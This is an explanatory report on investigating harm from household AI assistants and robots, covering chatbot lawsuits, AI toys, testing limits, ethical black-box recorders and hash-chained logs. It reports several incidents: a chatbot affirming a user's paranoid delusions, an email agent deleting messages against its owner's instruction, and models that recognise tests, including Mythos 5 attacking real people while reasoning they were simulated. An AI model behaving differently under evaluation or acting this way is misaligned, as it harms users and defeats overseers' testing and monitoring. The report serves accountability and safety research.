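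In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the Connecticut home they shared. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. The family says it cannot read the full record of his chats with ChatGPT. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that much of the available evidence comes from hours of videos Soelberg posted, in which he scrolled through his chats. In them, ChatGPT tells him that he is not mentally ill and affirms his belief that people are conspiring against him.

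The public chats include no specific discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has declined to provide the rest. Soelberg chose what to film, so the videos are a poor sample of his conversations. The missing ones might show that ChatGPT encouraged the killing, that it tried to calm him, or that he never mentioned a plan. Adams had never used ChatGPT, so her own phone held no chats that could help her heirs. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. It also said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress, but it did not address the merits of the claims. We found no later report on whether the estate has received the chats.

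A court can order such disclosure quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who she said would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a California judge ordered the company to give his chat logs to her lawyers by April 17. She was alive and knew enough to ask. (Whether families and estates should have a right to such records is a separate question.)

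None of these lawsuits has settled what ChatGPT's responsibility was. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the cases in a coordinated proceeding, which also includes the Adams estate's suit. In July, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) that the litigation could last for years. By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter law on defective products.

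Soelberg's estate has a separate case in federal court over his own death. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, but he refused on April 13, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that a ruling on whether the chatbot contributed to violence against Adams might not settle whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide.

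The San Francisco Focal reports that Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib says the family had thought Mathias was completely safe with ChatGPT. Lebanese security forces began examining his devices, and for three months the family had no information about what was on them.

### What the provider could see

OpenAI's software processed these conversations as they happened, long before any relative read them. The Raines allege in their complaint that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. They also say OpenAI could have cut such conversations off. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

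A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, raises the same issue for people who were not using the assistant. A lawsuit claims that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent in not telling the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The victims' families also allege that the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations, with no response from OpenAI. According to Edelson PC, a law firm bringing cases over the shooting, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized publicly. Seven families sued in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were present filed further complaints in September.

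A flag on a provider's server, like the entry about the broken alarm in Summers's care notes, helps only if somebody reads it and has a duty to act. Such a signal is also easy to overestimate after a death. Many users write about suicide or violence, but most will not go on to kill themselves or anyone else, and calling the police about all of them would itself do harm. The flags show that OpenAI could have looked more closely at these accounts, but not how many other accounts looked the same at the time.

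### Children and talking toys

A small child has little idea what a talking toy should say. Adults found the best-known problems with AI toys by testing them. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, held long conversations with several toys. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. The testers found that safeguards weakened as conversations went on, so a parent who tried the bear for five minutes might have heard nothing wrong. OpenAI, whose model the bear used, suspended FoloToy. FoloToy withdrew the bear for a safety review and soon put it back on sale.

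A parent may hear nothing when a toy's data leaks. Wired reported in January 2026 that Bondu, a maker of AI stuffed toys, had left more than 50,000 transcripts of children's chats open to anyone with a Google account. Two security researchers found the exposed chats after a neighbor of one of them mentioned ordering the toys for her children. Bondu closed the hole within hours and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used it.

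Journalists exposed another risk to children without examining any child's chats. Horwitz obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which treated "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child as acceptable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rules are evidence of what Meta permitted, but not of how many children had such conversations.

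### Earlier signals

In most of these cases, someone could have noticed a problem before the harm occurred or became public. The table leaves out the fires and the cases with the least public detail.

| Case | How the harm came to light | Earlier signal | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers, wrist alarm | Carer's morning visit | Fault report five days before the fall | Carers, alarm company |
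| Mr YZ, pull cord | His death and the inquest | Unintelligible words on the call | Call operator |
| Wongbandue, Meta chatbot | Family opened Messenger after his fall | The chats, and his sudden travel plans | Family, Meta |
| Raine, ChatGPT | Father searched the phone after his death | Messages allegedly flagged for self-harm | OpenAI |
| Adams, ChatGPT | Her killing, then her son's videos | The chats, some of them posted publicly | OpenAI, viewers of the videos |
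| Kumma, toy bear | Consumer group's tests | Unsafe answers in long conversations | FoloToy, by testing |
| Bondu, stuffed toys | Security researchers | Open access to the transcripts | Bondu |

The people in the third and fourth rows had families who cared about them and were close by. Linda Wongbandue knew that something was wrong and spent the day trying to stop it, but it didn't occur to her that a machine might have invited him. In Soelberg's case, part of the record was on YouTube, where strangers could watch his delusions being encouraged but had no obvious way to reach his mother.

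Letting more people see a signal does not help if each of them can assume that someone else is responsible for acting on it. Buckett found no clear division of duties between the care company and the local authority for reporting faulty alarms. A household robot could also involve a manufacturer, a remote operator and a software supplier.

Like the incidents with home devices, these cases are a skewed sample. Five of the seven in the table involve a death, which can bring in the police, a coroner or a lawyer with the power to demand records. If Summers had survived her night on the floor, there would have been no inquest, and the fault report might have stayed in notes that nobody read. If Wongbandue had missed his train and come home, his family might never have opened Messenger.

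## Can tests before sale replace observation in the home?

The consumer group that tested the talking bear Kumma found its unsafe answers without listening to any child's conversations. If providers could find every serious fault this way, nobody would need a record of what happens in a bedroom. People already accept kettles and washing machines that carry safety marks but keep no logs. Testing suits software particularly well, because a provider that finds a fault in one robot can fix every robot that runs the same program.

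A test result applies only to what the tester chose to examine. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), testers checking whether an AI system keeps working as conditions change must specify the system, the behavior they expect, the disturbances or failures they will consider, the procedure, and the standard for passing. A pass is therefore reassuring only if the buyer's home resembles the test conditions, the tester thought of the relevant hazards, and the system acts the same way after the tester leaves.

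### Trials in 30 unfamiliar homes

Summer Yue's email agent worked for weeks in a test inbox and then began deleting messages in her real one. Robots face a similar problem because every home has different objects in different places, as the robotics company Physical Intelligence points out in *π0.5* (2025).

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its robots on this problem in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put the robots to work there without new training. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed 56 percent of the trials. A version of the AI model that had not first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behavior completed 9 percent. Both versions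 had practiced the three chores elsewhere.

The 56 percent represents 237 successes in 420 trials with blind scoring, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, describes strict rules. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task. It got no credit for completing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to intervene even once for safety.

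These rules make the success rate more credible, but they hide how serious the failures were, which a worried relative would most want to know. In the 183 failed trials, a toy left under the sofa counted the same as a person stepping in to prevent an accident. The daughter with the frail mother could tolerate a missed toy every day. A trial could also count as a success if the robot put away every toy but scratched the floor or filmed a letter on the table.

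Testing three chores in rented homes also cannot show how a robot behaves when a toddler runs at it or a confused resident pulls on its arm, or after a year of wear and software updates. Figure tested the robots working autonomously, so the results don't show how remote operators behave, and 1X's NEO will partly depend on such operators.

The trials do suggest that differences between homes may become less of an obstacle. 爱范儿 reports that Figure's new model did as well across the 30 homes as its predecessor had at a single site, with half as much task-specific data. But Salvador notes that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

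### Hazards the tester has to think of

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would approve harmful instructions to a robot. They wrote 31 harmful tasks, including blackmail, theft and taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. They gave the tasks as text to four chatbots available in December 2023, without having a robot carry them out. The prompt told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of what the robot's vision system detected. In one run the chatbots rated how feasible each task was, and in another they also rated whether it was acceptable.

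Microsoft's Copilot rated one harmful task as acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight, and HuggingChat, which ran a Meta model, ten. The only one that all four accepted was moving a mobility aid away from its user without permission. The models are now old, and each answered every version of the prompt only once, so the counts are a poor guide to the robots on sale today.

The study is more useful as evidence of how much a test's result depends on its wording. ChatGPT and HuggingChat both rejected "sexual predation" as a task but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A tester who had named the hazard without describing the action would have passed them both. About an eighth of the chatbots' ratings were wrong when the prompt asked about acceptability, compared with a fifth when it asked only about difficulty. Residents will not usually ask a robot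 to consider whether their orders are acceptable.

Whether an instruction is harmful sometimes depends on the setting. In the study's blackmail task, the robot had to show someone a photo and say that everything would be safe if they put $200 in its hand. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that the same words could describe an ordinary sale in an art gallery. In a home, putting a wheelchair in the corner is helpful if its owner has just gone to bed, but cruel if she wants to leave the room.

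The study appeared in a journal in 2025. King's College London's announcement, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), reports the researchers' call for independent safety certification like that in aviation and medicine. But neither field relies on certification alone. Airliners carry flight recorders, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. Azeem and colleagues write that even a perfect score would not have shown that a particular robot was safe in use.

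Other tests cover what a robot's software does during a chore. *IS-Bench* (2025), a household safety benchmark by Lu and colleagues, has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 safety risks. It tests whether a model takes each precaution at the right point in the task. The timing matters because a robot could leave a pan unattended on a lit stove, then turn the stove off, and the kitchen would look safe at the end. The leading models of the time often failed to deal with risks that arose as they worked. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but often kept them from finishing the chore.

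Testers can safely stage a kitchen fire in a simulator, but a real kitchen may differ in important ways. *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) describes a real case of this problem. It presents a framework for auditing robots against the European Union's AI Act and applies it to robots that clean ventilation systems in hospitals. The robots' software learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and an auditor cannot easily see why it chooses a particular movement. Several organizations also share responsibility for the robots.

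The framework turns legal duties, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale, into criteria auditors can check at different stages of a robot's life. Lucaj and colleagues found that audits that started early helped the developers comply with the law and improve the system. They also found existing audit methods inadequate for robots, because evidence from a simulator did not guarantee safety in the real world.

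This was a single case, and it produced a conclusion about methods, not a measured accident rate. But a family kitchen is far less predictable than a hospital's ventilation system, so if success in simulation could not establish that the cleaning robots were safe, it is unlikely to do so for a household robot. The framework combines audits with monitoring after sale.

### When a system recognizes the test

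Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using this software in nearly half a million American cars. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

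The cars had passed their laboratory tests and would have passed more tests of the same kind. The deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone designing them to. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) writes that leading models have become more aware of being tested as they have become more capable.

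A model that notices tests does not necessarily behave worse outside them. A shop assistant who suspects that a customer is a company inspector may treat every customer equally well. The important question is whether the suspicion changes the model's conduct, and there is less evidence about that. The post by cheema examines audits that the AI company Anthropic ran on its own model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic scored 43 percent of the audit transcripts as showing that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, including whether it became better or worse.

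In July 2026 the AI model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

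A test can therefore make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when tested, or more dangerous if it misbehaves because it identifies the situation as fake. These studies tested only software models and agents, but a household robot that uses a similar model to choose its actions might have the same weakness.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests for known risks, together with monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. But the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)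 add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Monitoring a system in use may therefore also miss what a test missed, particularly if the monitor can see only the system's own account of its reasoning.

### What tests are good at

Tests are still the best way to find common faults, because they are cheap and do not require anyone to enter or record a home. If a robot drops one in every 20 glasses it picks up, a provider that has it pick up 100 glasses in a laboratory is more than 99 percent likely to see it drop at least one. FoloToy could have found its bear's unsafe answers before any child owned the toy by holding the same long conversations with it that the consumer group did.

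A short trial will probably miss a rare fault. If the robot grips a person's arm by mistake once in every 10,000 chores, a trial of 100 chores has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Once 10,000 households each ask for one chore a day, the same fault will hurt someone about once a day. A provider could run far more trials, especially in simulation, but simulated trials would help only if the simulated people moved and reacted as real ones do.

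Before sale, a provider can and should test whether a robot's access controls would stop someone like the Ring employee who watched women's bedrooms through the company's cameras. Product tests could not have identified him, because his misconduct was not a fault in the camera. They also cannot assess the character of an operator the provider has not yet hired or a relative who later gets the app.

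The product also changes after its sale. Each software update can alter how a robot's arm moves or how an assistant answers, so a provider would need to repeat its tests before releasing it. Those tests could draw on accidents that have happened in homes. If a robot bruised a woman's forearm while reaching past her for a glass, the provider could recreate the movement with a padded dummy and test every later version the same way. The provider would need to know where the robot's hand was, how hard it closed, and whether the software or a remote operator was controlling the robot.

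## What should a household robot or assistant record?

Accident investigators in fields such as aviation and health care ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) applies the same three questions to robots.

In the case of the bruised forearm, answering the first question requires a record of the position and force of the robot's hand at each moment. Answering the second requires a record of how the software classified the arm and who was in control. Answering the third requires the software version, so that the provider can find the other homes with the same fault. A log of only the hand's position and force might be enough to prove that the robot gripped the mother, but the engineers would have to guess what to repair.

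Investigators also consider things that should have happened but didn't, such as an alarm that a robot never raised. A log of a robot's actions will contain little about these omissions unless it also records failed attempts and regular status checks.

### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry a recorder, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They call it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one. In *Responsible Robotics*, a post for the Bavarian research institute bidt, Jirotka adds key decisions to what the recorder would store.

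*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard that is free to use. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behavior. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. Another gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The remaining entries, which make up most of the data, describe what the robot sensed and did. They can include sound clips, camera stills, touch and motion readings, battery level, users' commands and the robot's replies.

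The draft also has separate fields for a motor's commanded position and the position it reached. If the software commanded a hand to open and the hand kept closing, the investigator should suspect the motor before the AI model.

The draft's sample entry comes from a simple robot with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. These are its main fields:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
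| ebbD, ebbT | 2022:04:20, 16:40:20:000 | Date and time |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV 001 | -175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV 002 | 102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
| irSe 001 | 0.05 | Infrared sensor 1 |
| irSe 006 | 0.23 | Infrared sensor 6 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Decision code and reason |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum, a number for detecting errors in the entry |

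According to a comment beside the decision field, the robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right, but the entry itself contains only the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". Each manufacturer or operator decides what its codes mean, so an investigator would also need the code list.

The draft would need several additions to suit a robot with hands. In the entries about the robot's operation, every field for what it sensed, did or decided is optional, so a maker could follow the draft and record nothing about the arms. The draft has no dedicated field for grip force or for who is in control, although makers can define their own fields. It requires the recorder's version number but not the robot's. In the blog post *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the draft incomplete and invited comments.

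The suggested sampling rate is also too slow to record hand movements reliably. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and camera stills perhaps every ten seconds. A squeeze that lasts one second has an even chance of falling between two readings. At ten readings a second, the recorder would capture the same squeeze about ten times.

### Investigating staged accidents

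RoboTIPS, a research project based in Oxford and Bristol, tested the recorder by staging accidents and asking outsiders to investigate them. The exercise closest to a home setting, in July 2022, used Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot. Five volunteers acted out the accident beside the robot, which followed a fixed program (RoboTIPS, 2025). Two investigators, an accident expert and a robot safety expert, inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the robot's log. They correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident.

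Winfield describes a pilot of the same scenario held that April. A neighbor finds an older resident injured on the kitchen floor near an overturned chair. The robot, which should have called for help, is wandering about. The other volunteers played a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex, and only the person playing the resident knew the whole story beforehand. The pilot's two investigators also reached the right answer, although some testimony was unreliable. Winfield withheld their findings so that the next group of volunteers would not read them.

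RoboTIPS promised a full report on the July exercise, but no title on the project's *publications and useful links* page is clearly that report. The public account therefore describes the investigators' success without the evidence for it, and does not distinguish what they learned from the log from what the witnesses told them.

The 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues works through the same scenario with an invented log and testimony to illustrate which evidence might come from each. The log covers 24 hours and shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked the home's sensors, including at the time of the fall. Some of the robot's own sensors were also producing bad data. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection. The log contains no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it.

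The investigators learn the rest from witnesses. The resident remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping. The cleaner mentions wiping the whole robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex required, and the investigators conclude that this almost certainly damaged its sensors. The log alone would have shown that the sensors were faulty, but not why. The investigators find that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm.

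The fullest report of an exercise with real data is *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), which concerns a workplace device, a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things. In February 2024, the researchers staged two accidents with the suit. In the first, the wearer, Paul, scuffled with a co-worker, Mike, who fell and accused Paul of pushing him. In the second, Paul was lifting boxes alone when one fell on his face.

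The recorder stored 12 values a second, but a fault that day left it without readings from the sensors on Paul's muscles. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but the investigators could not be confident without the muscle readings. They were much surer about the second accident, because every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell. They correctly concluded that the suit had lost power, which the organizers had disconnected as part of the plan.

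However, a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros. This problem came up when the organizers interviewed the investigators afterward, and it led to a recommendation for a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. The investigators also wished they had read the log before interviewing anyone, so they could have asked more precise questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. They found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool to plot or replay it. The daughter in the earlier example would probably need such a tool even more.

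In June 2023, RoboTIPS also staged an investigation of a toy robot dog after a software virus had changed its behavior. The investigators again used testimony and the log to find the cause.

These results are encouraging, but they do not measure how much the recorder helped. No second team investigated the same accident without the log, and the project that designed the recorder also invented the accidents. The witnesses were cooperative adults who could describe what they had seen. In a home where the only witness has dementia, investigators would have to get from the log some of the information that the cleaner and the resident provided in the invented case.

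### Continuous recording, buffers and summaries

A device could keep everything, keep only the minutes around an incident, or write a short summary of each event. The storage required depends mostly on whether it keeps video. A robot camera producing 4 megabits a second would generate 7.2 gigabytes during the daughter's four-hour absence.

Suppose the robot also writes ten state entries a second, each 200 bytes long, recording its joint positions, grip force and control mode. Four hours of these entries take 28.8 megabytes, 1/250 of the video's size. Thirty days of continuous entries take about 5.2 gigabytes, less than one afternoon of video. Four hours of camera stills, taken every ten seconds, need about 442 megabytes if each still is 307,200 bytes, the size in one of the draft standard's examples.

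A rolling buffer saves space by overwriting its oldest data. The recorder in the draft standard works this way, keeping the most recent entries up to a fixed number. With the timing in the draft's example, it would write 36 regular entries a minute. If it had room for 400 entries, it would overwrite the evidence of an injury after about 11 minutes. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a crash normally stops the recording. A household robot may keep working after it bruises someone, and its recorder would then keep overwriting old entries.

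The buffer therefore needs a trigger, an event that makes the device save the buffer's contents permanently. Cars have used this design for decades. A car's event data recorder continually overwrites a few seconds of readings, such as speed, throttle and braking, and saves them when it detects a crash. In December 2024 the US road-safety regulator required these recorders to cover the 20 seconds before a crash, up from five, and to take ten readings a second, up from two. It gave carmakers time to comply, so many cars on the road still follow the older requirements. A robot that met the new requirements would save 200 state entries for each incident, or 40 kilobytes at the size assumed above.

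| Method | Stored from a four-hour afternoon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 7.2 gigabytes | Films everything the residents do |
| Continuous state entries | 28.8 megabytes | No picture of what the hand touched |
| One-minute video buffer with a trigger | 30 megabytes for each saved minute | Saves nothing if the trigger fails |
| Event summaries | A few kilobytes | Leaves out whatever the software did not count as an event |

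### Harm that does not set off the trigger

In the United States, a car's recorder must save its data if an airbag fires or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometers an hour within 150 milliseconds. This rule works well for collisions between cars, but it can miss a collision with a pedestrian. If a 1,500-kilogram car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the impact slows the car by only about 2.4 kilometers an hour, even if the two briefly move together. The recorder may save nothing about a crash that kills the pedestrian.

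A robot's trigger could fail for the same reason. A trigger that responds to sudden jolts would miss a hand closing slowly on a forearm. One that responds to strong grip force would catch it, but might also fire whenever the robot opened a tight jar. The provider could have the trigger respond only when the robot grips a person, but then the robot has to recognize that it is gripping a person. If its vision software misidentified the mother's wrist as the handle of a mug, that error would both cause the injury and stop the device from saving the evidence.

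The same problem arises in the invented case of the older resident, whose fall the robot never detected. A recorder that saved its buffer only after a detected fall would have saved nothing. The investigators could trace the fault because the log covered the whole day, including hours when nothing seemed wrong.

Some triggers for saving a recording do not require the robot to recognize harm. It could save its buffer whenever a remote operator connects or disconnects, a person takes over from the software, or a sensor stops responding. Residents could also press a button to save it when something worries them. These triggers could all miss a mistake the robot made on its own while the resident was too confused to press the button.

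The safest arrangement is to record the small state entries continuously and use triggers only for video and sound. The state entries have to be kept until someone has a reason to look at them. The daughter came home within four hours, but a carer found Anoush Summers about 16 hours after the earliest time she could have fallen, and a relative may not notice a bruise until the weekend. A month of entries would cover all three cases and take up little storage. But even without pictures, the entries can reveal a resident's routine, so a family may still have reason to refuse them.

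### Fields for a software assistant

A private assistant on a computer has no joints or grip force. An investigator needs to know what someone asked for, what information the assistant used, what it did and what happened as a result. Summer Yue's email agent, which began deleting messages in her inbox, illustrates the use of each field:

| Field | What to record | What it could settle in Yue's case |
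|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's exact words, with the time and account | Whether she told the agent to ask first |
| Data consulted | The instructions, messages and files the model received at each step | Whether her rule was still among them |
| Action and arguments | The command and its details, such as which messages to delete | What the agent tried to do |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and the exact action they saw | Whether the agent asked |
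| Result | The reply from the email service | How many messages it deleted |
| Software version | The versions of the model and the agent program, and their settings | Which other users might have the same fault |

A record of the data the agent consulted would have been especially useful. Yue believes that the agent lost her instruction when the program shortened a long conversation. A log of only requests and actions would show her clear rule and then the violation, so an investigator might conclude that the model had ignored her. If the log also contained the text the model received just before the first deletion, the investigator could check whether that text still included the rule.

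The same field could help identify an attacker. An email or web page can contain text that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its owner. If an agent sends a stranger a bank statement after reading such an email, a log of its actions alone would make the agent look like the sole cause. An investigator would need to see the email to find out who sent the instruction.

The full text the model reads takes more space to store than the other fields. If the model receives 400 kilobytes of text at each of 200 steps, storing it all would take 80 megabytes. Most of the text stays the same from one step to the next, so the program could store only the changes, plus a full copy whenever it shortens the conversation.

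Each recorded approval should identify the specific action the owner approved. If an owner agrees to "clean up the inbox" and the agent deletes 3,000 messages, an entry marked only "approved" would make it look as if the owner had accepted the deletion. The recorded result should come from the service that carried out the action, because the agent's own statement is not evidence that it finished the job.

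For a voice assistant, the request field should include a short sound clip as well as text. The draft standard allows the field for commands to contain speech that the robot has already converted to text. When an Echo sent a family's private conversation to a contact in 2018, Amazon said the speaker had misheard background talk as a series of commands. A text-only log could have shown a valid request, a contact's name and a confirmation. A recording would let an investigator hear that nobody had made the request. For similar reasons, the 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues recommends ideally keeping both the raw audio and the text.

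### The model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Keeping that text might seem the easiest way to answer the investigator's second question, why the accident happened. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes a similar proposal for robots with an ethical governor, a component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. An ethical black box would store the governor's internal states so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

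This could work for a governor that follows explicit rules, because the recorded steps would be the ones that produced the decision. But a language model may write down one reason while something else in its input or training determines what it does.

An explanation requested afterward is weaker still. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues point out that it may not be faithful to the robot's actual decisions. They worry that a judge who doesn't know how these systems work might accept whatever a robot says. When Yue accused her agent, the admission it wrote was an explanation of this kind.

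The developers of the ethical black box hope it will help robots answer users who ask why they did something. The draft standard notes that a robot's control system would have to read the recorder to answer from its own log, which would break the rule that data flows only one way. A separate program could instead read a copy of the log and write the explanation, but its explanation could also be wrong.

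Reasoning written before an action is still worth keeping because it can contain clues that a list of actions lacks. When Järviniemi and colleagues studied the AI model Mythos 5, its reasoning often included the claim that its targets were simulated, an excuse that a record of the attacks alone would not have shown. The log should store such reasoning in its original form, separately from sensor readings and the replies of other services, and label it as the model's output. An investigator could use it to decide what to check next. If the text written just before the robot's hand closed mentions a mug, engineers would start with the vision software and the camera image. If it mentions the mother's wrist, the fault may be more serious.

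## How can a record show that it has been altered?

If a log shows a robot's hand closing hard at 2:33, the provider that stores the log may want to change that entry, and so may a relative who used the robot to hurt someone. The draft standard for the ethical black box offers little protection against either. Its entries contain a checksum that reveals accidental damage, but anyone who edits an entry can calculate a new checksum to match.

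A tamper-evident log makes changes to a record noticeable but cannot prevent them. The basic technique is more than 30 years old. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for AI agents, traces it to work by Haber and Stornetta on proving when someone wrote a digital document.

### A chain of five events

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter of the input gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

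In a hash chain, the device calculates each entry's hash from the text of the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

The table shows a chain for the afternoon of the bruise. Its four-character hashes are invented to keep the example short.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:04, robot starts the dishes by itself | 0000 | 7c1e |
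| 2 | 2:31, operator connects | 7c1e | b2a9 |
| 3 | 2:33, left hand closes with unusual force | b2a9 | 41d0 |
| 4 | 2:34, operator disconnects | 41d0 | e86f |
| 5 | 2:50, robot finishes the dishes | e86f | 9b35 |

Suppose someone at the provider changes "unusual force" in entry 3 to "normal force". An auditor who recalculates the hash of that entry will now get something other than 41d0. The forger can replace 41d0 with the new hash, but entry 4 still contains the old one. Each repair moves the problem one entry further along:

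| What the forger has changed | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 3 | Entry 3 does not match its own hash |
| Entry 3's hash as well | Entry 4 contains the old hash of entry 3 |
| Both hashes in entry 4 as well | Entry 5 contains the old hash of entry 4 |
| Both hashes in entry 5 as well | None, unless someone else has kept 9b35 |

A forger who controls the whole log can therefore rebuild the chain from entry 3 onward, and a laptop could do this for a million entries in seconds. For this reason, *Traceable World State* (2026), a log design for robots, describes its chain as tamper-evident only if something outside the attacker's reach, such as a signature or a separately stored hash, can expose replacement of the whole chain.

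The simplest remedy, called anchoring, is to give another party a copy of the latest hash. If the daughter's phone holds 9b35, the forger would need to find a different set of entries that also ends in 9b35, which is not feasible with a real 32-byte hash. The copy also reveals when entries have been deleted from the end of the record. Without it, someone could delete entry 5, and the remaining four would still form a valid chain.

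The copy of the hash protects only the entries the device wrote before sending it. If the robot sends its latest hash at midnight, a forger can rewrite the 2:33 entry until then, even after the daughter has come home and complained. Sending a hash every minute would leave the forger at most a minute, and a month of these hashes would take up only 1.4 megabytes.

A failed check shows that the data changed, but not who changed it or why. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that two programs can write the same event differently, for example with the fields in another order, and so produce different hashes. Designers have to choose one exact format in advance, or a routine software update could look like a forgery.

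### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A hash chain makes it inconvenient to check a single entry. In a log of 1,024 events, checking entry 3 against the final hash requires all 1,021 later entries, which might describe a whole afternoon in the house.

A Merkle tree solves this problem. The device hashes each of the 1,024 entries and then combines the hashes in pairs, which gives 512 new hashes. It pairs those to get 256, and so on. After ten rounds only one hash is left, called the root, and the outside party keeps it.

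To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the provider supplies the entry and the hashes needed to recalculate the root from it:

- the hash of entry 4
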